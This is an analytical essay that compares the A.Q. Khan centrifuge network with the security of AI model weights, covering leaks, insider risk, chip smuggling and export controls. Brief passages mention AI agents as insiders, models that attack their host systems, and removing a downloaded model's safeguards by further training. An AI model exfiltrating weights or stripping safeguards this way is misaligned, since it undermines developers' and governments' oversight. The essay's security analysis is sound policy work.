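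Later events support part of their argument. Iran built the P-1 in large numbers, so Khan clearly shaped its programme. An analyst at their Institute for Science and International Security wrote in 2005 that Iran and North Korea might now reach industrial-scale enrichment with little further outside help, and that prediction held up well. If Khan's help mattered, it mattered most at the beginning, and the arrests of his suppliers in 2004 came too late to undo it.

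### What the drawings left out

Other writers doubt that the sales saved much time, because the network could not easily sell tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, gives the example of the American blueprints that Soviet spies obtained during the Second World War. The blueprints were explicit knowledge, which anyone can copy, but they did not contain the experience of the people who had worked from them. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as Factor*, points out that analysts of nuclear proliferation seldom discuss tacit knowledge as a barrier.

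Montgomery (2005), in *Ringing In Proliferation*, reviewed the technical progress of Iran, North Korea and Libya and concluded that none had significantly cut its development time. He disagreed with writers who believed that only aggressive export controls or regime change could stop such states. He reasoned that if the buyers lacked tacit knowledge, they still depended on more experienced countries such as Pakistan, so governments should concentrate on those suppliers.

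In his later essay, Montgomery goes further and argues that the sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Khan had stolen a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and his plans were incomplete and inaccurate. The machine was also harder to make than the one Pakistan had planned before it adopted Khan's. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its design, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took an average of two. Iran and Libya then bought the difficult design and had less industry to make it with.

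Khan agreed about the buyers, saying that Iran and Libya "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how". He had an interest in saying so, because it made his sales seem less harmful, but Libya's history supports him. The official who turned down his offer in 1984 thought the country lacked the people for it. According to the IAEA, Libya repeatedly changed which government bodies ran the programme between 1986 and 2003, and it blamed these changes for the loss of its records. RUSI notes that much of the equipment had barely left its packing crates.

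The unopened crates are weaker evidence of poor Libyan engineering than they seem. Most of the L-2 parts had been in Libya for a year at most, and without rotors even excellent engineers would have had little reason to unpack them.

Montgomery also argues that buying from Khan made the programmes easier to find and disrupt. All the customers needed similar parts, so intelligence services knew what to look for, and exposing Khan also exposed his buyers. Knowledge of the machines also helped in sabotaging Iran's centrifuges, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. These disadvantages were real, but they resulted from the work of the intelligence services, which had found sources inside the network. A supplier they had failed to infiltrate could have sold the same drawings without exposing his customers.

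Montgomery's 2005 conclusion still fits Libya, but it fits Iran and North Korea less well. Iran had 19,000 centrifuges nine years later, and North Korea had 2,000 within five years. In a later essay, he accepts that North Korea did better. North Korea chose the P-2 over the P-1 and moved quickly to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. He points out that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan did not materially speed up its first bomb. That is a good point about the first bomb, but North Korea could still have enriched uranium years earlier because of Khan, and Montgomery accepts that the centrifuges have added to its stockpile.

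Kemp's six-year figure for Pakistan must measure a later stage than first enrichment, because Khan's laboratory first enriched uranium in 1978, less than two years after he founded it. Along with a difficult design, Khan brought Pakistan his experience and his supplier contacts. Albright and Hinderstein believe Pakistan's industry was too weak to have built centrifuges without extensive foreign help. If they are right, the simpler machine might have taken Pakistan much longer than the two-year average.

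### Countries that had no Khan

To learn how other countries had built centrifuges, Kemp studied 21 programmes in 20 countries, examined what the machine itself requires, and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran (MIT News). He concluded that technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources". Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites the same research in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* but says that 13 of the 20 states built enrichment facilities with no outside help, and adds that several others could have done so.

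If this is right, a determined country could have built a simpler centrifuge without Khan, and Iran might have lost little by never meeting him. Kemp also drew on secret government studies that had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. One of these, by the American contractor Union Carbide, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could build a centrifuge plant in secret, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. The study therefore supports Kemp on whether such a country could succeed, and Albright and Hinderstein on how long it would take.

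Kemp's view of export controls supports this. He accepts that controls make the work harder by forcing a country to develop the technology itself and spend time fixing the problems that arise, as Jenkins explains. A supplier who gets round the controls can save the country some of that time. Khan sold both basic and better centrifuges, and Kemp thinks controls are useful for keeping the better ones out of reach, even though they can't stop a country from building a basic one.

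The comparison has limits. Kemp's list includes Italy and Sweden, whose engineers and factories Libya could not match, so their success doesn't show what Libya could have done. A study of centrifuge programmes also leaves out countries that never started one because it looked too hard. Most of the countries he studied did not build a weapon, and building a working centrifuge is much easier than running a plant large enough to supply a bomb. Technical directors can explain well how a programme developed, but they have reason to credit their own staff. In 2003 Iran was still telling the IAEA that it had made its centrifuges on its own.

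Kemp's two-year average is little help in judging how far the sales advanced Iran. At that pace, a programme that began in 1987 would have had a working centrifuge in 1989, ten years before Iran put UF6 into a P-1. But with only three researchers, Iran would almost certainly have missed the 1989 date whichever design it used.

Kemp makes an exception for Libya and possibly Iraq. He thinks the hard part today is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that these two states' own politics, bureaucracy and culture held them back. He and Montgomery therefore largely agree on Libya. Controls can make such weaknesses worse. A supplier like Khan can make up for some of them by delivering finished equipment, but he cannot run the buyer's programme.

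### Who gains most from a supplier

Khan's help should have mattered most to countries with capable engineers but no proven design. North Korea fits this description best. It already made missiles that Pakistan wanted to buy, and it turned a few sample machines into a production line. His help should have been worth little to countries whose industry was strong enough to manage without him, or to countries that could not use what he sold.

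North Korea also got the better centrifuge. If the 2,000 machines Hecker saw performed like Pakistan's P-2s, they could do 10,000–12,000 SWU a year, enough to produce 50–60 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or about two weapons' worth. The same number of P-1s would have produced enough for about one. On these assumptions, copying the P-2 gave North Korea enough uranium for roughly one extra weapon a year from a single hall. This is a better measure of Khan's contribution than the number of years he saved North Korea, since nobody knows when it would have built a centrifuge of its own or how good that centrifuge would have been.

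Iran probably gained some years too, mostly from the second sale, when it had more complete drawings and more people to use them. The evidence does not support a more exact estimate. Libya never enriched any uranium, so Khan's sales did not speed up enrichment there.

The size of an order partly reflects the buyer's weakness, so the three cases don't show that buying more makes a country slower. Libya ordered a complete plant because it could not build one, while North Korea needed only samples. Montgomery similarly writes that the states seeking help are often those least able to use it.

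The value of the help also changes over time. In Iran, three researchers could do little with the drawings in 1990, but the country still had them after it had gained a workshop and a larger staff. An analyst judging the sale after six years would have called it a failure, but would have had to reconsider after 20. Libya, by contrast, had only about six years between receiving its first assembled machines and handing its drawings to inspectors.

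## Who lawfully holds AI model weights, and what has leaked, 2023–2026

The weights of an AI model are files, so a developer that gives someone a copy still has its own. Most users never receive a copy. They type into an app or send requests over the internet, and the model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes several levels of access. Some developers let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone can download.

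Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the risk that a legitimate holder will pass them on matters mainly for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The leading closed models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and in late 2025 they were up to a year ahead of the best open-weight models.

### Who has a copy

| Holder | What it usually has | Reason |
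|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | The original and working copies | Training, testing and running the model |
| Cloud host | Copies on its own servers | Running the model for customers |
| Government | A copy on a closed network | Using the model with classified data |
| Commercial partner | Access, sometimes a copy | Building products or running the model in-house |
| Outside evaluator | Access, rarely a copy | Testing for dangerous abilities |

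Only some of a developer's staff need to handle the weights. Engineers who train the model or keep it running may need to, but salespeople and lawyers do not. The company largely decides how many people can copy the files.

Cloud hosts have copies because few developers own all the computers they use. Amazon, for example, runs Anthropic's Claude for its own cloud customers. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model, and someone with enough control over the machine might then be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security, and confidential computing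 ranked fourth in importance.

Evaluators can usually test a model by sending it questions, so they have little need for its weights. Bengio and colleagues mention that developers can give auditors full access before a release, which allows more thorough tests but may create another holder of the weights. Most commercial partners build products on a model that someone else runs, but a customer with confidential data may want to run the model on its own machines.

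### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

The best-documented transfer of a closed model's weights to a government site is OpenAI's to Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its newest supercomputer, Venado. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, the company would work with Microsoft on the project, and researchers from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share access.

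On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that Venado was running o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model, on a classified network. Its planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and guarding against biological threats. OpenAI's *US Department of Energy collaboration* confirms the deployment.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at the laboratory with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's August announcement does not mention the briefcases, so this detail depends on the reporting of Joshua Keating, who wrote the article and visited the laboratory in January 2026.

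It is less clear when the weights moved onto the classified network. Keating writes that scientists first used Venado for a wide range of research and that it moved to a secure network in August. The laboratory says only that the move happened "earlier this year". If Keating's dates are right, the weights were on a less restricted system for about three months after they were delivered under guard.

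Triad National Security, a private company, manages Los Alamos for the National Nuclear Security Administration, a federal agency, so a contractor has custody of the government's copy. Scientists at all three laboratories can query the model, but this does not give them the weights. The much smaller group who administer the machine are more likely to be able to copy the files.

The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. This makes the weights harder for an outsider to steal, but OpenAI also cannot monitor the model's use or switch it off remotely, as it can with ordinary customers. OpenAI has to rely on the laboratory's security, which is probably stricter than most companies'.

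### Two leaks from authorised recipients

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, a link to the files appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. They presumably came from someone Meta had approved, but nobody has publicly identified the person.

Meta asked websites to take down copies, but Bengio and colleagues, writing about published weights, explain that such requests have a limited effect. Removing a model from a site makes it harder for casual users to get, but a determined person can look for a copy elsewhere or keep one on a private computer. The developer also cannot force anyone who has the files to install a later safety fix. In July 2023 Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download, so the original leak soon mattered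 less.

The second leak came from a customer of the French developer Mistral. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online and spread through 4chan. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Some users had suspected that Mistral leaked it deliberately, because the company often released models without an announcement.

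Miqu was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch said the company had distributed it "quite openly". The leaked copy was quantised, meaning someone had stored its numbers less precisely to make the files smaller. In most early tests it still matched or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had published, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

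The copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can identify where a file came from. Mistral may have used it to trace the copy to a customer, though VentureBeat does not quote Mensch as saying so. A watermark can help a developer decide whom to stop supplying and may discourage other customers from leaking, but it cannot undo a leak.

Neither developer was guarding its model very closely. Meta wanted many researchers to have LLaMA, and Mistral was sharing a model it already considered old. The leaks therefore reveal little about how often the holders of a tightly guarded model would pass it on. But they show that a licence or a customer relationship was not enough to keep these weights private, even though neither recipient is known to have sold them.

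### The record on theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are consistent with this, because the files apparently came from people who had permission to hold them. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence against secret theft, however. Copying the files leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer that does notice may not disclose the theft.

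Attackers have reached other parts of companies that hold weights. Bengio and colleagues cite an intrusion into the email systems of Microsoft, which is both a developer and a cloud host.

### RAND's five security levels

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five levels of security by the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably stop.

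| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations |

Insider threats first appear at level 3, but they matter at higher levels too, because a state can bribe or threaten an employee instead of breaking into a computer. RAND's recommendations include keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to the weights.

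A level describes the protection around a particular copy of the weights. If a developer at level 4 gives a copy to a partner at level 2, an attacker can steal the weights from the partner instead. Unless each new holder is at least as secure as the developer, the developer's precautions lose much of their value.

Bengio and colleagues report that some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders (level 3), while others have made no public security commitments. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. Developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing buildings and the hardware supply would probably take years. Companies also lack governments' classified intelligence about likely attackers.

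### What developers promise

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, their plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Under most of these frameworks, the company tests for a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tightens its precautions if it finds one. Several of the versions in force late that year, which Bengio and colleagues compare, include security measures.

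- OpenAI requires security controls for a model with "High" capability. If a model reaches "Critical", the company promises to halt further development until it meets a stricter standard.
- Anthropic ties its security standards to numbered AI Safety Levels. The third applies to models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.
- Google links its capability thresholds to RAND's security levels 2, 3 and 4.
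- G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, lists encryption and multi-party access controls at the third of its four levels.

Multi-party control prevents anyone from accessing the weights without someone else's approval. It is one of the more direct protections against insiders, although it can fail if two people collude or if the approver accepts every request without checking.

When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its level 3 standard had to stop, though the standard still covered ordinary employees. Anthropic thereby acknowledged how hard it is to stop someone with deep knowledge of a system and lasting access to it, but those are the people best placed to take the weights.

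The frameworks set their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, not by who receives it. This works reasonably well while only the developer has a copy of the weights. Once a host or government has a copy, protecting the weights also depends on contracts and on the recipient's own rules, which are often confidential. Bengio and colleagues note more generally that cloud providers, developers and the companies that host models share limited information about risks with each other.

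Outsiders can rarely check whether a developer keeps its promises. There are no standardised external audits, and a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled them unevenly. Governments have begun to make some practices compulsory. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its code of practice gives developers of the most advanced models guidance on information security. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Bengio and colleagues thought it was too early to judge in detail how such laws would change companies' practices.

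The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues focused most on attacks by states. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as most important, ahead of sharing information about threats and incidents. Audits of AI companies ranked seventh, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth. The agenda also calls for vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, but this was not among the top ten priorities.

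Three of the agenda's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments. The paper discloses that the company could profit from more auditing, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias in the recommendations. Even so, the ranking records the opinions of a small group and does not measure which precautions work best.

### Smuggled chips

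Stolen weights are of little use without computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the restrictions have created an illegal trade in the chips. This trade resembles the buying network that Khan ran for Pakistan more closely than any known leak of weights does.

Like Khan's buyers, the smugglers order through front companies and lie to suppliers about who will use the chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research group in Washington, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. Their median estimate is 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to rely on press reports, online advertisements and other partial evidence.

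Southeast Asia is an important route, and enforcement there is thin. When Grunewald and Fist wrote, the American export-control agency had one officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading suppliers about who would use a set of servers. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and Singapore's law minister said the authorities did not yet know whether that was their final destination.

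American prosecutors brought a similar case that November against four people in Florida, Alabama and California. According to the indictment, the group bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never dealt in property despite its name. Prosecutors said the group had sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that it routed shipments through Malaysia and Thailand.

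In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors alleged that others in the wider scheme had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". The Khan network had similarly relabelled centrifuge parts in Dubai.

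On the day of that announcement, President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell H200 chips to approved customers in China. Smugglers have less to gain when buyers can get the same product legally, so how much they smuggle depends on both which chips the United States restricts and how well it enforces the rules.

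## Where the comparison with model weights holds and where it fails

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison between the Khan network and the spread of AI model weights. The closest work, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), cites Khan's procurement as one reason inspectors had to look beyond declared nuclear sites. But it covers AI only as a tool that could help a country build a bomb, not as something that could itself be sold the way Khan sold centrifuges. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from the two histories, and the AI history is only a few years long.

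Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare an AI chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant and a trained model to enriched uranium. They find the comparison encouraging because governments have tracked nuclear material for decades. But they see "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". Scientific information has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb, whereas weights let someone with moderate skill in machine learning skip the most expensive step, training the model. Khan sold both information and equipment, so his case helps show where the two technologies differ.

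### Trusted insiders

Khan could sell centrifuges because he ran the laboratory and its guards reported to him. No published account describes anyone at an AI developer with that much freedom. But Khan needed that freedom because he moved crates across borders for more than a decade. Someone copying model weights needs access for only a few hours, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions could do it. The comparison therefore holds for the risk of an insider selling the technology, and an AI developer probably has more potential sellers than Pakistan had.

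Insiders have already taken valuable AI files other than model weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI code. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from that year in *Situational Awareness*, says he was caught largely because he raised suspicion by starting prominent companies in China. A more careful employee might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Developers also have to worry about AI agents that work inside their systems, a kind of insider Pakistan never had to consider because a centrifuge cannot copy itself. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked rules on what agents may access as the third most important priority in AI security. They also ranked research on models that attack the computers hosting them among the five most cost-effective priorities.

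### What the holder gains by looking away

Pakistan's leaders ignored warnings about Khan because he was producing what they needed for the bomb. His sales also did them little harm at first, because KRL's centrifuges worked just as well after Iran had some. An AI developer has much more to lose, because a rival with a copy of its model could offer the same service without paying to develop it. A company is therefore unlikely to approve a secret sale of its best weights.

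A company is more likely to be careless with its weights than to sell them. *Lock Down the Labs* argues that a security measure that slows research by 10% could hurt a company whose competitors don't adopt it, even if the country would benefit from every company accepting the delay. War on the Rocks (2025) reports the opposing view that companies already have strong incentives to act responsibly. Both can be true, because a company can be determined not to sell its weights and still be reluctant to pay for strong protection. It may also hesitate to investigate a star engineer or a large customer.

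The comparison is weak for companies but fairly strong for governments that hold weights. A government could give a copy to an ally in return for something it badly wanted, as Pakistan probably did with centrifuge technology when it was buying North Korean missiles. There is no public evidence that this has happened with weights. If it did, the transfer would be state policy, and the developer's security rules would not prevent it.

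### Allies with other priorities

The United States tolerated Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s because it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. A Pakistani journal article, *Illicit Trade in Nuclear Black Market and Present-Day Challanges*, argues that national interests still override a state's wish to prosecute people who break the rules.

AI policy involves similar conflicts. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled exports of advanced chips and some model weights worldwide. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Commerce Department's export-control agency formally withdrew most of the rule in November 2026. That month it also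 required new licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on. Yet its announcement, BIS (2026), also says the United States wants other countries to adopt American technology.

Washington would probably hesitate to punish a partner that leaked weights if it also needed that partner's data centres or investment, so this part of the comparison holds. But the American government has an advantage it lacked with Pakistan, because many of the leading developers are American companies. It can set conditions before the technology leaves the country instead of having to persuade a foreign laboratory afterwards.

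### Partners who don't know the end use

The comparison with the Malaysian factory's machinists fails for the weights themselves. Most of Khan's suppliers saw only a small part of a centrifuge, so they could believe a false story about what the part was for, or claim that they had. Weights are useful only as a more or less complete set, and a cloud host or partner that receives them knows what it has.

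The comparison works better for computing power. A company that rents out servers may not know that its customer is running a stolen model, or for whom. The American government has a similar worry about data centres in third countries that give Chinese companies access to chips they could not import. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to such companies. A smuggler can exploit the word "knows" by giving the exporter a plausible cover story, as Khan's traders did when they gave suppliers a believable use for each part.

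Selling weights also takes fewer people. The network had about 50 active members and many more suppliers, and the intelligence services found sources among them. A sale of weights might need only an engineer and a buyer. Far fewer people could then inform on the sale or make a mistake, so investigators would probably find it harder to discover.

### A million parts and one file

Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges with about 100 different components each. A large AI model might have a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. If each takes up one byte, the file is one terabyte (8 trillion bits), which a connection carrying a billion bits a second can transfer in about 2.2 hours.

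| | Libya's enrichment plant | Model with a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| What has to move | About a million parts, plus pipework and UF6 | One file of a terabyte |
| Countries involved | 13 | As few as one or two |
| Time | More than three years, and still incomplete | About 2.2 hours at one gigabit a second |
| Equipment needed to use it | 10,000 centrifuges in cascades | One or two servers |

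The last row is based on the memory of common AI chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, so two servers can hold the model with some memory left over. Eight of the newer H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes, so one server is just enough. Some developers store each parameter in two bytes, which doubles both the transfer time and the memory needed, but the transfer still takes less than five hours.

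The table exaggerates the contrast in one respect, because Khan sold information too. Libya's drawings for both centrifuge models fitted on two compact disks, which the same connection could transfer in about 11 seconds even if they were full. Centrifuge designs were therefore even easier to send than a large model is now. The real difference is how much more the recipient needs. Someone with the weights needs a couple of servers, but Libya, even with the drawings, still needed a million parts and people who could assemble them.

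### What the buyer can do with it

The need for tacit knowledge did much to limit the damage from Khan's sales, but running an AI model takes far less practical skill than enriching uranium. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) notes that in some cases stolen weights would give a thief full use of a model "at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it". A buyer as poorly prepared as Libya could probably hire someone to get the model working.

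Model weights take less engineering skill to use than centrifuge drawings. This difference is usually a reason to doubt the comparison, but it makes a leak of weights more serious than a sale of drawings. North Korea's engineers could make good use of what Khan sold, while Libya's could not. Weaker customers would get much of the same benefit from weights as stronger ones. A model also isn't used up as UF6 is, so its holder can keep using and copying it indefinitely.

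Tacit knowledge still matters for building the next model. *Lock Down the Labs* argued in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods OpenAI used to make the model. A buyer of weights gets the product without learning how to make a better one. Khan's customers were in almost the opposite position, since they got the means of production and had to make the product themselves.

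Someone who has a working model may also still be unable to cause great harm with it. Enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, as Sastry and colleagues point out, while a capable model has many, most of them harmless. Montgomery argues that emerging technologies may spread more easily because they are digital, but that they don't by themselves determine whether nuclear weapons spread. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* is less reassuring, because it argues that AI may reduce the tacit knowledge a weapons programme needs. The two works differ partly over how far a model's advice can replace practical experience.

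The comparison fails most clearly on how much skill and equipment the buyer needs. A leaked model would be easier to use than Libya's crates of centrifuge parts, so anyone who treats the two as equally hard to use would underestimate the danger.

### No ship to stop

Libya's order took so long to deliver that intelligence services could choose when to act. RUSI writes of the seizure of the BBC China's cargo that no seizure in the two decades since has been quite as significant. A transfer of weights, by contrast, could be over before anyone noticed it, and would look much like any other large file transfer.

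A developer can gain some time by limiting how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights. At 10 megabits a second, a terabyte takes more than nine days to transfer, and at 1 megabit a second it takes about three months. A security team then has a realistic chance of noticing the transfer. But the limit works only on systems the developer controls, so it does nothing about a partner who already has a copy.

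After a leak, governments can still control the chips needed to run the model. Chips are physical goods that cross borders, so smuggling them resembles Khan's trade, though Sastry and colleagues point out that chips are harder to detect at a port than nuclear material because they aren't radioactive. Running a copy of a model also takes few chips. The 400 A100 chips that American prosecutors say a group in the United States sent to China could run about 25 copies of the trillion-parameter model, assuming they were the 80-gigabyte version.

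The November 2026 rule shows how difficult it is to set a threshold. Its licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies starts at computing power equal to about 760 H100 chips. Two servers with 16 chips in total can run one copy, so a customer could run more than 40 copies without reaching the threshold. The rule may still limit customers who want to train a frontier model or run an existing one for millions of users, since they need far more chips.

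The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that high-performance models no longer need a connection to a large data centre, so inspections modelled on nuclear safeguards are no longer enough. This is right about small-scale use, which could happen in an ordinary office. Controlling chips is more promising against users who want to operate at large scale.

Recovering every copy of a leaked model is as difficult as recovering every copy of Khan's drawings, so the comparison holds here. Any copy of the weights that investigators miss is a complete model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that users who can download a model can also bypass its built-in safeguards, for example by training it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves would not face the legal and commercial pressures that encourage developers to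 deploy their models safely.

### How quickly a leaked model loses value

The designs Khan took from the Netherlands in 1975 were still useful three decades later, when Iran was installing thousands of centrifuges based on them. AI models become outdated much faster. A RAND study of algorithmic improvements found that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a competitor could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power. If the original took $400 million of computing power, the competitor would need about $50 million, even without cheaper chips.

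A thief who wants to compete commercially or militarily therefore has to act quickly or keep stealing newer models. An insider who stays in place could supply them, much as the network followed its P-1 sales to Iran with P-2 drawings. The risk of misuse fades more slowly than the threat to a technological lead. If a model can help someone plan an attack when it leaks, it will still be able to do so five years later, unless defenders have fixed the weakness the attack relies on.

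Open-weight models also limit how much a leak helps the recipient. Özcan and colleagues observe that these models are rapidly catching up with closed ones. If the best open-weight model is six months behind, a leak saves the recipient at most about six months of waiting for a comparable model to download, whereas Khan may have saved North Korea years.

An essay in Lawfare takes this kind of objection further, calling it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying AI to its rivals. According to another Lawfare essay, Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Governments can restrict the use of open-weight models at home in this way, but such bans do not take the files away from foreign users. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights,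 but argues that export controls can still work at other points.

A delay of six months can still be valuable. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on computing power may affect when a capability spreads more than whether it does, and that society will need to use the extra time to prepare. The same applies to protecting weights. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, for example, six months may be enough to repair many of the most important systems. The delay may also be longer for models that a developer has decided not to release.

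The open-weight objection therefore shows that withholding weights keeps a capability from others only for a short time, and that protecting every model equally would waste money. It is most convincing for models only slightly better than what anyone can download, and least convincing for a model with a dangerous new ability that no public model has.

### Fewer copies

Searching ships and recovering files will not do much to protect weights, so precautions have to work before a copy leaves its holder. The simplest precaution is to make fewer copies. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site holding the weights has a 1% chance of leaking them in a given year, and that the risks are independent. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5% with five sites and about 39% with 50.

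Developers can limit the number of copies by letting most partners use a model remotely. But customers with confidential data may not be able to send it to someone else's computers. Los Alamos, for example, could hardly have used OpenAI's model on a classified network without its own copy. Developers also need copies on many servers to meet customer demand, and those copies need the same protection as one in a research centre.

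Strong protection takes time as well as money. War on the Rocks points out that secure data centres take years to build, while leading models advance in months. A developer that starts building only once its model is dangerous will have to delay the release or accept weaker security. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights also concluded that companies may need to start investing well ahead of time.

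### Oversight that insiders don't control

KRL's security staff reported to Khan, whom they should have been watching. An AI developer can avoid this mistake by having the people who monitor access to the weights report to someone outside the research team, such as the board. Senior staff should face the same checks as everyone else. The overseers also need the power to act, since Pakistan's intelligence service reported Khan to the president with little effect.

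The US National Security Agency (NSA) tightened its controls after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked many of its secrets in 2013. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the agency began to require two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data, and it monitored staff for unusual activity. Anne Neuberger, then its chief risk officer, said the agency had to accept that "trusted insiders could pose real threats".

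These methods would slow research and could drive people away. AI Frontiers notes that much of the top research talent originally came from China, and strict vetting might exclude or discourage some of these researchers. A developer can limit these effects by applying the strictest checks only to staff who can copy weights. It would still be at a disadvantage if its competitors did nothing, which is an argument for a common legal standard.

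### Duties that follow the weights

Khan's goods passed through so many hands that the original supplier often did not know where they ended up. A partner that receives weights should therefore take on the same duties as the developer. It should protect the file to the same standard, report any leak and get permission before giving anyone else a copy. Auditors would need to inspect the systems directly rather than rely on paperwork, because Khan's network used false end-user certificates.

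The AI Diffusion Rule would have come close to this. Companies that wanted general permission to build AI data centres abroad would have had to meet 19 requirements, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. These included vetting staff and keeping records, and the strictest concerned the security of model weights. Sending controlled weights to another country, or to someone else in the same country, would generally have required a licence.

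The rule had considerable drawbacks. CSIS warned that it would offend close allies such as Poland and the Baltic states by leaving them out of the most trusted group. Countries in the middle group might build their own AI industries to avoid depending on the United States. Because the rule exempted published weights, it also gave developers a reason to publish them. A narrower rule that covered only the few most capable models would give other countries less reason to object.

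When the US government withdrew the rule in November 2026, it also removed the export category for model weights. Its new chip controls apply when an owner resells the chips or changes their use, even if that owner had no part in the original sale. American export rules are therefore now stricter for the chips that run a model than for its weights, although someone with a leaked copy could replace the chips more easily than the weights.

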